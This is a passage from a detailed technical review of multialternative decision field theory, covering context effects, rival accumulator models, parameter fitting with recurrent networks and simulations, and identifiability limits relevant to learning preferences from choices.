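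This mechanism depends on chance fluctuations, so noise helps it but weakens the similarity effect. Roe and colleagues' main illustration of the compromise effect uses a noise level at which, by their own calculations, the similarity effect disappears. But they also checked 484 combinations of noise and inhibition, and large regions produced the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together. The tradeoff over noise also predicts the individual differences that Katsimpokis and colleagues later found, in which people with strong attraction effects tended to have strong compromise effects and weak similarity effects.

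### Additive utility and probit as special cases

Two older models are restricted versions of MDFT. The weighted additive model is MDFT with S set to zero so that nothing carries over between steps, no noise, and attention fixed at its average, w, instead of switching. The preferences are then C × M × w, which comes to −0.025 for the salad, 0.575 for the burrito and −0.55 for the pasta. Each is the student's additive value for that meal (2.80, 3.20 and 2.45, respectively) minus the average of the other two, and the ranking is the same.

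When S is the identity matrix, decision field theory reduces to the model of choice proposed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, a form of probit. Preferences then neither decay nor inhibit each other, so each one is the sum of an option's valences so far. Sums of many random steps are approximately normally distributed, by the central limit theorem, so choosing the option with the highest sum at a fixed time is a probit choice. The errors are correlated because similar options do well at the same moments.

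Roe and colleagues use the same normal approximation for other values of S, so choice probabilities under the fixed-time rule still look like those of a probit model. But a new option can now change the averages and correlations of the existing ones, which is why MDFT, unlike a random utility model, can violate regularity.

### Time pressure

Inhibition builds up gradually because it depends on preferences, which start at zero. In the cafeteria example, inhibition from the pasta has added only 0.04 to the salad's preference by the second step, compared with about 2.8 in the long run. MDFT therefore predicts that time pressure will weaken the attraction and compromise effects. Time pressure should have little influence on the similarity effect, which depends on attention rather than inhibition.

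When Roe and colleagues proposed this in 2001, the evidence was indirect. One study had found larger attraction effects in people who took longer to respond, and another in people with more motivation to deliberate. But when Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) had 40 people choose repeatedly among three gambles, in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people who took longer on average did not show larger context effects. Within individuals, slower choices went to the target slightly more often, by 2.7 percentage points in attraction trials and 3.8 in compromise trials, but the attraction difference could easily have been chance and the compromise difference was marginal. This is not a strong test, since participants set their own pace and may have been slow because a choice was hard. Imposing deadlines would test the prediction more directly.

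### Rival models

The leaky competing accumulator (LCA) also has decay and switching attention, but in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, Usher and McClelland make every option inhibit every other equally, however similar they are. They also stop options with negative preferences from boosting others through inhibition. The attraction and compromise effects come instead from loss aversion in the comparisons between options. Car A has no disadvantage against its decoy, while B has a large disadvantage on quality against both. Usher and McClelland argue that a theory of choice needs loss aversion anyway, citing an experiment in which people choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56 to 44, but 90 per cent of those already given one of the two kept it. MDFT's inhibition doesn't explain this by itself, though a head start in P(0) could represent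 a bias towards what a person already has.

Loss aversion is a less natural explanation for context effects when people have nothing to lose. *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, by Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, describes experiments in which people judged which of three suspects was most likely to be guilty, given the strength of two eyewitnesses' evidence. All three context effects appeared. The suspect favoured by the decoy received 53 per cent of choices, and the competitor 40 per cent. The paper's model, MLBA, uses neither loss aversion nor moment-to-moment fluctuation. It converts the attribute scores into a rate for each option, and preferences then rise steadily at those rates until one reaches a threshold. Because the model has no fluctuations, the likelihood of the data has an exact formula, which makes the model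 easier to fit. MLBA also predicts that the size of the similarity effect is linked to deliberation time, which Trueblood and colleagues confirmed in an experiment. This result fits MDFT less well, because MDFT predicts a fairly constant effect. However, *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal*, by Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, shows that MLBA depends on a fine balance between two opposing factors, which small changes in the options can upset.

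*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) proposes a model in which people count how many comparisons each option wins, rather than adding up the sizes of its advantages. The model is based partly on eye-movement studies, which show people looking back and forth between two options on one attribute. The person compares two values at a time, and the winner gets one point whatever the margin. A 10 per cent advantage wins half the time, and a 20 per cent advantage almost always wins. People compare similar options more often, so the target gains many points from easy comparisons with its decoy. Deliberation ends when one option's score is far enough above the average, typically after two or three comparisons.

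Some of the comparison values come from memory, so the prizes someone has seen recently can affect how they value money. For someone who has just seen prizes of £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, £200 is more than five of the seven. If the same person had instead seen £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, it would be more than only two of the six. An experiment with these two sets of prizes found the predicted difference in how people valued money. If Noguchi and Stewart are right, this is a problem for preference learning, because an evaluation that MDFT would store in M as a fixed taste may partly reflect earlier questions.

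### Objections to the distance function and inhibition

The original version of MDFT required only that inhibition weaken with distance. It gave no formula for this, and Roe and colleagues set the entries of S by hand for each example. Berkowitsch names the incomplete distance function as one of the restrictions that had hindered empirical comparisons between MDFT and other models.

The predictions depend on the details of the formula. With the cafeteria parameters, a decoy burrito that is half a point worse on both attributes has an inhibitory link of 0.078 to the real one, enough for a sizeable boost. If the decoy is a full point worse on both, the link is 0.002 and the boost almost disappears. The link weakens so fast because the formula gives greater weight to overall differences in quality, a choice Rahgooy and colleagues justify by people's tendency to discard dominated options quickly.

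Usher and McClelland object to the boost itself, in which an option's negative preference helps its neighbours through an "inhibitory" connection. They note that many models of perception rule this out because of its side effects. Tsetsos, Usher and Chater simulated MDFT and LCA in *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010) and concluded that LCA explains the context effects more robustly.

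As a side effect, the model can select an option that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose the cafeteria offers three soups, which score 1, 1.5 and 2.5 on both taste and health, and there is no noise. Attention makes no difference because each soup has the same score on both attributes. With the parameters from the lunch example, the worst soup's preference sinks towards −20 and boosts the middle soup, which is similar to it. The best soup is too different to benefit. After about 150 steps the middle soup overtakes the best one, and their preferences settle at about 12.9 for the middle soup and 12.3 for the best. A student who chose after that point would take a soup that is one point worse on both taste and health.

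Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li replied that the threshold rule makes MDFT more stable and less prone to such violations. It does in this example: with a threshold of 10, the best soup wins after 16 steps, long before the middle soup catches up. In *Postscript*, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater (2010) accepted the point and agreed that MDFT captures most of the existing data on these reversals. But the reply depends on the threshold, because at 12.5 the best soup would never reach it and the middle soup would win. Anyone fitting MDFT therefore needs to check that the fitted threshold and inhibition don't lead to choices like this, especially for people who deliberate for a long time.

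Eye-tracking evidence suggests that the kind of inhibition MDFT proposes may be important for some people and nearly absent in others. Molter and colleagues recorded where 40 participants looked as they chose between gambles. The model that best explained the choices overall gives a gamble's value less weight while the person is looking elsewhere. It has no special mechanism for context effects, and it underestimated the strongest attraction effects. In a search of many combined models, the researchers found that adding similarity-dependent inhibition improved predictions for the participants with strong attraction effects. Nine of the 40 chose the target in more than 70 per cent of their choices between target and competitor.

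## Fitting the model to observed choices

People differ in how strongly the other options affect their choices, as Molter and colleagues' participants did, so a learner has to fit MDFT to each person's own record of choices. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of that record under those values, and maximum-likelihood estimation picks the values with the highest likelihood.

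The logit model has a simple formula for the likelihood, but MDFT has one only when the learner knows or assumes how many deliberation steps the person took. Rahgooy and colleagues designed their neural network for the harder case, in which deliberation ends when it reaches a threshold.

### When the number of steps is known

After a fixed number of steps t, the preferences are approximately normally distributed, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe them. If all preferences start at zero, the means are

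mean(t) = (I − S)⁻¹ × (I − Sᵗ) × C × M × w

The covariance starts from the variation in a single step, Φ, which comes from switching attention and from noise:

Φ = C × M × Ψ × Mᵀ × Cᵀ + σ² × I

Here Ψ is the covariance matrix of the attention vector W(t), σ² is the variance of the noise, and the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. The feedback matrix S then carries each step's variation forward:

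covariance(t) = Φ + S Φ Sᵀ + S² Φ (S²)ᵀ + … (t terms)

The student chooses the salad if their preference for it is higher than their preference for either the burrito or the pasta. Subtracting each of those two preferences from the preference for the salad gives two correlated, normally distributed differences, and the probability of choosing the salad is the probability that both are positive. This probability is an integral, which a computer evaluates numerically, as it does for a probit model.

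With only the salad and the burrito on the menu, the calculation fits on one line. Each step changes the burrito's lead by +8 if the student thinks about taste and by −8 if they think about health. The average change is 0.55 × 8 − 0.45 × 8 = 0.8, and the variance is 63.36. The two dishes are too different to inhibit each other, so nine-tenths of the lead survives each step. Leaving out the noise:

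| Steps | Average lead of burrito | Standard deviation | Probability of choosing burrito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 56% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 62% |
| No limit | 8.0 | 18.3 | 67% |

The exact figure for one or two steps is 55 per cent, so the normal approximation is already close. The student's tastes are the same in every row, but longer deliberation averages out some of the randomness in attention, which makes the choices more consistent.

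### Assuming unlimited time

In most choice data, nobody has recorded the number of steps. Berkowitsch and colleagues deal with this by letting t go to infinity. The term Sᵗ then vanishes, provided that all the eigenvalues of S are smaller than 1 in size, which means that old preferences fade instead of growing. The covariance stops changing too, so it must satisfy

covariance = S × covariance × Sᵀ + Φ

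This is a set of linear equations, so a computer can solve them directly for any trial values of the parameters, without adding up thousands of steps.

Berkowitsch and colleagues describe this as assuming that people decide once their preferences have settled on specific values. Strictly, only the distribution of preferences settles. The student's attention keeps switching, so the burrito's lead still varies with a standard deviation of 18 in the last row of the table.

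With all three dishes on the menu, inhibition also affects the salad's preference. In the long run, the pasta adds about 0.04 × 6.8 = 0.28 to it at every step, while a tenth of the salad's total preference decays. The salad's average therefore settles at about 2.5 instead of −0.25.

According to the covariance formula, the student never picks the pasta when there is no noise, but the pasta's inhibitory links lower the burrito's share of choices from 67 to 60 per cent. A learner that left out inhibition would have to attribute this drop to a weaker interest in taste.

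Berkowitsch and colleagues also needed a distance function for options with more than two attributes, because their participants chose between digital cameras that differed in five. Their function uses the attention weights as exchange rates. For the student, one extra point of health makes up for 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82 points of taste, so a dish with one more point of health and 0.82 fewer points of taste is equally good overall. Like the formula in the cafeteria example, the function gives extra weight to differences in overall quality. This extra weight was 12 in their first study, and they estimated it from the data in their second.

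For three cameras with five attributes, this leaves seven or eight numbers to estimate: four free attention weights, the noise variance, φ1, φ2 and sometimes the extra weight on quality. Berkowitsch and colleagues fill M with the cameras' actual attribute values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than estimating it, so only w can reflect a person's tastes.

If deliberation time is unlimited, the model no longer predicts response times or the effects of time pressure. It also loses the head start that P(0) can give to a familiar option. With a decay of 0.1, about two-thirds of that head start remains after four steps, but none remains with unlimited time.

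The assumption can also distort the estimates. Suppose the student always chooses between salad and burrito after two steps, and so takes the burrito on 55 per cent of days. A learner who assumes unlimited time and a decay of 0.1 will estimate the attention to taste as 0.51 instead of 0.55. If the learner also estimates the decay, they could get the attention weights nearly right by wrongly concluding that the student forgets everything from one step to the next, when the student is actually deciding quickly.

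Hancock, Hess and Choudhury (2018) show in *Decision field theory* that the sacrifice is unnecessary. They rearrange the covariance into a single column of numbers, which turns the long sum into a geometric series with a closed formula for any number of steps. The number of steps can then be estimated as another parameter.

They compared the two versions on surveys about travel. For 389 Swiss rail users choosing between two routes, the best estimate was 122 steps, and the unlimited-time version fitted just as well. For 368 British commuters choosing among three trips, the best estimate was 3.8 steps. Allowing for this raised the log-likelihood from −3,676 to −3,599, a large improvement for one extra parameter. (A step has no fixed length in seconds, so 3.8 steps is not a measurement of how long the commuters thought.)

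The same work shows how easily a poor set-up can distort the parameter estimates. An attention weight is a probability and can't be negative, so MDFT can't represent an attribute that people want less of. When Hancock and colleagues entered travel cost as a positive number, the estimated attention to cost was 0.0005. When they reversed the scale so that cheaper trips scored higher, it was 0.47. Someone who took the first estimate literally would conclude that rail users don't care about fares. The units matter too, and Hancock and colleagues got the best results by standardising every attribute. They also had to run 100 trials from random starting values to find a good place to begin the search.

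### When a threshold ends the deliberation

Under the threshold rule, the number of steps varies from one choice to the next and depends on the preferences themselves. The normal distribution then no longer describes the preferences at the moment of choice. The student reaches step 20 only if no dish passed the threshold in the first 19 steps, but the formula for 20 steps includes all the deliberations that would already have ended. A correct calculation has to follow every path that three linked preferences can take below the threshold, and there is no general formula for this. (With two options only the difference between them matters, and Hancock and colleagues note that researchers can then estimate a threshold instead of a number of steps.)

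The learner can still estimate the choice probabilities by simulation. For each trial setting of the parameters, a program runs the model thousands of times and uses the share of runs that end in each option as that option's estimated probability. This works for any model that a computer can run, but it makes the search for the best parameters difficult. Two batches of runs with identical parameters give slightly different likelihoods, so a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. The search is also large if M is unknown, because ten dishes with two attributes have 20 scores to estimate.

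### A network whose weights are the model's parameters

Rahgooy and Venable proposed another approach in 2019, using a recurrent neural network, which repeats the same calculation and feeds each result into the next round. MDFT already has this form, since each step computes new preferences from the previous ones. Their first version assumed a fixed number of steps and learned only M. In 2021, they and Busemeyer extended it to learn w as well and to handle deliberations that end at a threshold.

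One pass through the network is one step of deliberation:

| Part of the network | Part of MDFT | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Input, drawn at random at each pass | Attribute attended to, with probabilities w | Learned or held fixed |
| Connections from attributes to options | Evaluation matrix M | Learned or held fixed |
| Connections from options to valences | Contrast matrix C | Held fixed |
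| Connections from old preferences to new ones | Feedback matrix S | Recalculated from M, φ1 and φ2 |

Every weight in this network is a quantity in the psychological model, unlike the thousands of weights in an ordinary neural network trained to predict choices, which have no individual meaning. After training, the learner can therefore read the student's estimated score for the burrito's taste directly from the corresponding weight.

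Training uses backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It needs a measure of error, and Rahgooy and colleagues use the hinge loss. If a deliberation among n options should have ended in option c, the loss is

loss = sum over the other options of max(0, m − P(c) + P(other)) ÷ (n − 1)

The loss is zero if c beats every other option by at least the margin m = 0.01, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

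### Training without a record of attention

A record of choices includes the dish that the student picked, but not what the student attended to at each step. If it included both, fitting the model would be a standard classification problem. The network would take in a sequence such as health, taste, health, and training would adjust the scores until the network returned the dish that the student picked. The program can generate its own sequences, but there is no data on which dish the student would have chosen after any of them.

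Rahgooy and colleagues get round this by conjecturing that sequences leading to the same choice have a similar trend in how much attention goes to each attribute. If so, any sequence with the right trend can stand in for the real one. To check, they ran one MDFT model through four batches of 100 deliberations. The runs that ended in each option had a distinct average trend, which looked much the same in every batch. This support is modest because it comes from a single model with three options. They also treat attention as the only source of variation in MDFT's choices, which overlooks the random noise in the valences.

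The training procedure matches simulated runs to observed choices by how often each option is chosen. Rahgooy and colleagues illustrate it with a person who chose option 1 three times, option 2 twice and option 3 five times. With its current parameters, the network also makes ten choices, but picks option 1 six times, option 2 once and option 3 three times. It has three runs too many for option 1, one too few for option 2 and two too few for option 3.

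The program ranks the six runs that ended in option 1 by their final preference for it: 5, 5, 2.5, 2, 1 and 1. It keeps the top three, on the assumption that they are the most typical of how the person comes to choose option 1. It then relabels the other three at random, in this case one as a choice of option 2 and two as choices of option 3. The labels now match the observed counts of 3, 2 and 5, and the program computes the loss for each run against its new label. Four of the ten runs show the effect:

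| Run | Final preferences for options 1, 2 and 3 | Network's choice | Label after alignment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 0.3, −1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 1, 0.3, −1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In run 4, option 3 should now have won but finished 3.5 behind option 1 and 1.8 behind option 2. Adding the margin to each gap and averaging gives 2.66. Backpropagation then raises option 3's scores on the attributes that received attention in that run and lowers those of the other two options. In the next round, similar sequences are more likely to end in option 3.

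The full procedure starts from random values and repeats four operations:

1. Simulate 100 choices from each choice set, running each deliberation until a preference passes the threshold.
2. Relabel runs until the counts match the observed frequencies.
3. Compute the hinge loss and adjust M, w or both.
4. Recalculate S from the new scores.

Training ends after 150 rounds, or earlier if the loss almost disappears.

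The loss depends on the scores only through these labels. Once the simulated frequencies match the observed ones, no run needs a new label, and almost every run has a loss of zero. Training then has nothing left to correct, even if the scores differ from the person's. The procedure also never identifies the attention sequence behind a real choice, so it can reproduce the observed frequencies with incorrect scores.

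### Tests on simulated choosers

Rahgooy and colleagues tested the method on artificial choosers, whose true parameters they knew. They created four datasets of ten problems each. In every problem, they gave 5, 7 or 10 options random scores between 1 and 10, formed 10 or 20 choice sets of three options each, and used MDFT to generate the choices. They compared their network with a program that maximised a simulated likelihood.

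The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true and the learned choice distributions, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. The second measure was the share of pairs of options that the learned M put in the wrong order on an attribute. Guessing would get half of these wrong. When the programs had the true w and had to learn only M, the averages were:

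| Options, choice sets | Divergence: network | Divergence: likelihood | Misordered pairs: network | Misordered pairs: likelihood | Seconds to train: network | Seconds to train: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 0.012 | 0.103 | 22% | 31% | 69 | 110 |
| 7, 10 | 0.011 | 0.149 | 31% | 35% | 143 | 331 |
| 10, 10 | 0.012 | 0.173 | 30% | 42% | 64 | 243 |
| 10, 20 | 0.011 | 0.104 | 31% | 37% | 190 | 369 |

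For a person who chooses each of three options equally often, the network's divergence of 0.011 corresponds to moving about 10 percentage points from one option to another, so the network reproduced the choices fairly well. The likelihood program's divergences of 0.10 to 0.17 correspond to moving around 30 points, which is a poor fit.

The scores were much less accurate. Rahgooy and colleagues say the network came very close to recovering the original rankings, but it put 22 to 31 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. A recommender system that relied on these scores would often be wrong about which of two dishes the student finds tastier.

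Lack of data is not the main reason for these errors. The first dataset included all ten possible sets of three from its five options, and the network still misordered 22 per cent of pairs. For ten options, doubling the number of choice sets from 10 to 20 did not reduce the errors.

When the programs were given the true M and only had to learn w, both recovered the attention weights to within about one percentage point. The likelihood program was slightly more accurate and took 4 to 8 seconds, compared with 14 to 73 seconds for the network. An ordinary search works well when only one number is unknown, and the network has no advantage in that case.

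Learning M and w together was harder. The network again matched the choices, with divergences of 0.010 to 0.014, but its estimates of the attention weights were poor. They diverged from the true weights by 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the likelihood program. The true weights all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so always guessing 0.5 would have given a divergence of about 0.01 on average and 0.03 at worst. Both programs did worse than that average because many combinations of M and w produce almost the same choices.

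### How far the comparison can be trusted

The likelihood program probably did poorly on M more because its search was weak than because likelihood is a poor criterion. The true scores reproduce the choices exactly, so a successful search would have ended with a divergence near zero. On the first dataset, however, the divergence was 0.103 when the program was given w, and only 0.023 when it had to estimate w as well. Withholding w shouldn't improve the fit, so the search must have been getting stuck.

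The likelihood method uses MATLAB's fminsearch, a search routine that doesn't use gradients. Routines of this type tend to struggle with ten or more unknowns and a noisy target. The network has gradients for every score, which is a practical advantage, but a likelihood method with a better search might have matched the network. The training times are also hard to interpret, since one program ran in PyTorch and the other in compiled MATLAB.

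Rahgooy and colleagues also helped the network a lot by giving it the true values of φ1, φ2, the distance constant b and the noise variance, along with the threshold for each choice set. They describe the training data as choices and deliberation times, but the formal problem contains thresholds instead of times. A researcher can time a person's deliberation, but can't observe how strong a preference has to be before the person acts on it. The thresholds in the tests ranged from 5 to 15, so a learner that had to guess them could be wrong by a factor of three.

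The network also learns from the distribution of choices in each set. Estimating that distribution for a real person would require offering them the same three options many times. Even 50 repetitions of ten sets would mean 500 choices, and people may start to remember their earlier answers. Rahgooy and colleagues list learning from single choices and testing on human data as future work.

Every chooser in these tests was an MDFT model, so the results show how well the method works when its psychological assumptions are exactly right. The paper also lists only four ranges for the five randomly drawn parameters, so it is unclear how much the options inhibited each other. If inhibition was weak, the tests provide little evidence about how well the method handles context effects.

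### More attributes and human participants

The distance formula in the 2021 version works only for two attributes. In *A Multi-Attribute Extension of MDFT*, Tate, Venable and Fries (2026) extend it to more attributes by applying the same formula to each pair and combining the results. For a dish with taste, health and price scores, the program would compute distances for taste and health, taste and price, and health and price. They report that the extended model still produces the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. Berkowitsch and colleagues' function instead treats all the attributes at once.

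*Extending MDFT-RNN to Multi-Attribute Decisions* (Tate, Venable and Fries, July 2026) was the first paper to apply the network method to human choices. Its data come from an "insider attack game", in which participants repeatedly decide whether to attack or withdraw while the experimenters vary the cues they see. The researchers train a separate model for each participant, then run the fitted model as an ordinary MDFT simulation and compare its predicted attack rate with the real one.

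Tate and colleagues also introduce a way to learn only part of M. Each column of M holds the scores on one attribute, and the program can block updates to chosen columns during training. In the cafeteria, if the student had rated the taste and health of every dish, the learner could fix those two columns and learn a third for some influence the student didn't mention. Tate and colleagues fix the columns that correspond to signals in the experiment and learn the hidden ones. This reduces the number of unknowns, which should help with the problem of learning M and w together, but any error in the fixed columns will push the learned ones away from their true values.

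The published abstract gives no figures for accuracy, so it is too early to say how well the method works on people. The game is also a limited test of MDFT, because participants have only two options. Subtracting one option's preference from the other's in the update equation gives

difference(t + 1) = (1 − φ2 + s) × difference(t) + new difference in valence

where s is the strength of the inhibition between the two options. Inhibition and decay appear only as a single number, so more inhibition has the same effect on the difference as a better memory. The context effects that set MDFT apart from simpler models need a third option.

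### Other ways of learning from simulations

Other accumulator models also lack a usable likelihood, and many researchers who fit them now train neural networks on simulations too, though for a different purpose from Rahgooy and colleagues. These researchers draw many parameter values at random, simulate a dataset from each, and train a network to infer the parameters from the dataset. Training is slow, but the network can then analyse a new person's data almost instantly. It returns a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each parameter value is given the data. If several combinations of M and w fit a person's choices equally well, a posterior could show this, whereas Rahgooy and colleagues' method gives a single answer.

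But any change to the model usually requires a new network. In *CogFormer* (2026), Huang, Schumacher and colleagues built a prototype that handles many related models by giving the network a description of the model along with the data. Their second version, reported in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (November 2026), trained for about a day on one graphics processor, using 192 million simulated datasets. It covers more than 14 billion variants across three families of accumulator model. The variants differ, for example, in which parameters are free and which experimental conditions affect them.

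On simulated data, the network's typical errors were only slightly larger than those of networks trained for a single model. For the best-known family of models, the errors were 0.054 and 0.046 respectively, relative to each parameter's range. On data from three experiments with human participants, the fitted models reproduced the main patterns in choices and response times. Their response times were off by an average of 15 milliseconds in one experiment and 110 in another. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the psychological models themselves. This is plausible, but such errors are hard to separate from errors in the fitting.

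None of the three families describes choices between options with several attributes. The researchers used 12.8 million further simulations to extend the network to the linear ballistic accumulator, the part of MLBA in which options race towards a threshold, but its errors on that model were almost twice those of a specialised network. For MLBA, *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for Likelihood-Free inference in sequential sampling models* (2024) proposes a method that simulates choices and deliberation times and uses the results so far to decide which parameter values to try next. MDFT is just as easy to simulate, so either the network or this method could in principle replace the alignment procedure and treat the threshold as one more unknown.

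The work closest to Rahgooy and colleagues' project is *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which aims to learn what people value from choices that show context effects but uses a different model of the mind. The model assumes that a person has only a rough idea of how good each option is and makes error-prone comparisons of the options on each attribute. The person combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected value, with no accumulation over time. A decoy helps its target because seeing the target beat the decoy is mild evidence that the target is good.

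An observer can't see these rough impressions, just as Rahgooy and colleagues' learner can't observe attention. To compute a likelihood, the observer would have to average over every impression the person might have had. De Peuter and colleagues train one network to approximate the expected values and a second to approximate the resulting choice probabilities. They then use the second network as a fast substitute for the likelihood when fitting the model to human choices.

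De Peuter and colleagues also checked the values they inferred from people's choices against separate rankings. In one dataset, participants had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked larger sets of districts. The values inferred from the pairs misordered about 19 per cent of the ranked districts, compared with 42 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model. This is better evidence than a match between predicted and actual choices, because the rankings were not used in the fitting. However, the inferred values agreed with the rankings only when the researchers added a penalty that kept the parameters describing how people choose close to values they considered plausible.

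Such outside information is still needed even with more computing power. Huang and colleagues also tried to fit the attentional drift diffusion model, in which a person gives less weight to an option while looking at the other one. Neither their general network nor one trained specially for that model could reliably recover the size of this discount, although both recovered the other parameters. Because both networks failed on the same parameter, the data probably don't determine it.

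## What choices alone cannot reveal, and what response times add

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters predict the same data. If a model is not identifiable, the learner cannot determine some things about a person, no matter how many choices it collects. Similarly, two models are indistinguishable if they predict the same data but describe different mental processes. In either case, the learner can fit the choices perfectly and still infer the wrong preferences.

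When Rahgooy and colleagues' network learned the scores M and the attention weights w together, it matched the choices but estimated w poorly, because many combinations of M and w produce similar choices.

### Different tastes, same choices

Some of these combinations are exactly equivalent. A second student might score the salad 5 for taste and 1 for health, the burrito 1 and 5, and the pasta 3 and 2, and think about taste 45 per cent of the time. These are the original student's scores and attention with taste and health swapped. MDFT treats both attributes alike, so it predicts identical choices for the two students from every menu. But an assistant that mistook the original student for the second one would suggest a burrito when asked for something healthy.

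Both programs in the tests started from random values, so nothing steered them toward the right version. If a program recovered everything else perfectly but swapped the attributes in half the problems, its weights would diverge from the true ones by about 0.02 on average. The network's averages were 0.04 to 0.07, so swaps can't explain all of its error.

Adding a point to every dish's taste score also changes nothing, because valences and distances depend only on the differences between dishes. So we can't tell from the choices whether the student finds the cafeteria's food delicious or just tolerable. Doubling every score, the threshold and the standard deviation of the noise also changes nothing if the sensitivity φ1 falls to a sixteenth of its value. Rahgooy and colleagues avoided this last ambiguity by giving the network the true threshold, noise and φ1.

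In all these cases the number of deliberation steps stays the same too, so timing the student wouldn't help. The learner needs outside information about the attributes. Tate and colleagues fix the columns of M that are already known, which would rule out a swap. Rahgooy and colleagues plan to restrict the scores to particular types of function, such as S-shaped curves. That might help if, for example, the health score had to be a function of the dish's calories.

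### When MDFT is a probit model

Problems remain even when the learner knows the scores. In *Decision Field Theory: Equivalence with probit models and guidance for identifiability*, Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022) assume that the learner knows them and has to estimate the attention weights, the noise, φ1, the decay φ2 and the number of steps. They prove that, under this assumption, MDFT is equivalent to a type of probit model in four cases.

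The proof applies when deliberation lasts a fixed number of steps and all preferences start at zero. MDFT and the probit model then both calculate choice probabilities from a multivariate normal distribution, so they give the same probabilities whenever the means and covariances match. In a probit model, the average difference between salad and burrito depends only on the attributes of those two dishes. In MDFT, the pasta can change that difference by inhibiting one of them more than the other. The models therefore match when there is no pasta or when inhibition has no effect.

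| Case | Why the third option has no influence | What choices can determine |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Inhibition has had no time to act | The noise; decay and sensitivity drop out of the model |
| High sensitivity | The options are too far apart to inhibit each other | Only a combination of decay and number of steps |
| No memory decay | Setting φ2 to zero also removes inhibition | The noise and the number of steps |
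| Two options | There is no third option | In theory, possibly everything |

The equivalent probit model differs from the standard one because its covariances come from shifts in attention, so they change from menu to menu. Choices between the salad and the burrito are very noisy because each dish is much better on one attribute. Choices between two dishes that differ little on both attributes would be less noisy.

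In the high-sensitivity case, the model is not identifiable. It is also indistinguishable from a model without decay. A person with decay φ2 who deliberates for t steps makes exactly the same choices as one who forgets nothing and deliberates for T steps, where

T = ((2 − φ2) ÷ φ2) × (1 − (1 − φ2)ᵗ) ÷ (1 + (1 − φ2)ᵗ)

The salad and the burrito are far enough apart for this formula to apply. The student takes the burrito on about 62 per cent of days under any of these descriptions:

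- they deliberate for 9 steps and forget nothing
- they deliberate for about 10 steps and lose a tenth of each preference at every step
- they deliberate without limit and lose a fifth at every step

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

Szép and colleagues found a real example among the models that Hancock and colleagues had fitted to Swiss rail journeys in 2018. The estimated sensitivity was very high, the decay was 0.18 and the number of steps was 112. Szép and colleagues changed the decay and number of steps to 0.09 and 10.7, then to zero and 9.9. Each time, the predicted probabilities changed by less than one percentage point for about 97 per cent of the 3,492 choices. The exceptions were mostly pairs of very similar journeys, which could still inhibit each other. The data are therefore consistent with travellers either deliberating at length and forgetting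 or deciding quickly with perfect memory.

A learner can avoid the problem by fixing the decay at zero or by assuming unlimited time, as Berkowitsch and colleagues did. But then the learner's conclusions about memory or deliberation time come from the assumption rather than the data. Szép and colleagues also suggest rescaling the attributes, which makes an extreme sensitivity less likely, or including preferences the person had before deliberating. They leave open whether the full model is identifiable with three or more options and moderate sensitivity.

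### Data that contain only pairs

The two-option case matters most for AI, because developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses. With two options, decay and inhibition combine into a single number that acts on the difference in preference, φ2 × (1 − exp(−φ1 × D²)), where D is the distance between the options. One pair isn't enough to separate φ1 from φ2, but many pairs could in principle, since the number changes with D, and Szép and colleagues found no theoretical obstacle. The Swiss data, which consisted entirely of pairs, show how this can fail in practice, because the number is nearly the same for every pair when the sensitivity, φ1, is high.

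Fitting fixed-time MDFT to pairs means fitting a probit model whose noise depends on how the two options differ. This may still predict better than Bradley–Terry, since people may well find some trade-offs harder than others. But the only evidence about inhibition would be how consistently people choose between similar and dissimilar options. Using an estimate of inhibition from such data to predict an attraction effect among three options would be a long extrapolation. Collecting some choices among three options would test that prediction directly.

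### The drift diffusion model

Response times are the most readily available extra evidence. Researchers usually model them with the drift diffusion model (DDM), which describes a choice between two options, X and Y. The balance of evidence starts at zero and fluctuates at random, with a variance of 1 per unit of time. It also drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, which represents how much more the person values X than Y. The person chooses X when the balance reaches a threshold a, and Y when it reaches −a. The threshold represents how cautious they are. The DDM is close to two-option MDFT with a threshold, no decay and very small steps.

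The model has simple formulas for both kinds of data:

P(X) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. For a drift of zero, the mean time is a². The total response time also includes the time the person needs to read the options and press a button.

| Threshold a | Drift v | Probability of X | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
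| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.93 |

Increasing the drift from 2 to 3 hardly affects the choices but shortens the mean time by almost a third. In 100 choices, someone with a drift of 2 would pick Y about twice on average, but one in six such people would never pick it, and neither would most people with a drift of 3. Over those 100 choices, the mean times for the two drifts would differ by more than four times the standard error of the difference.

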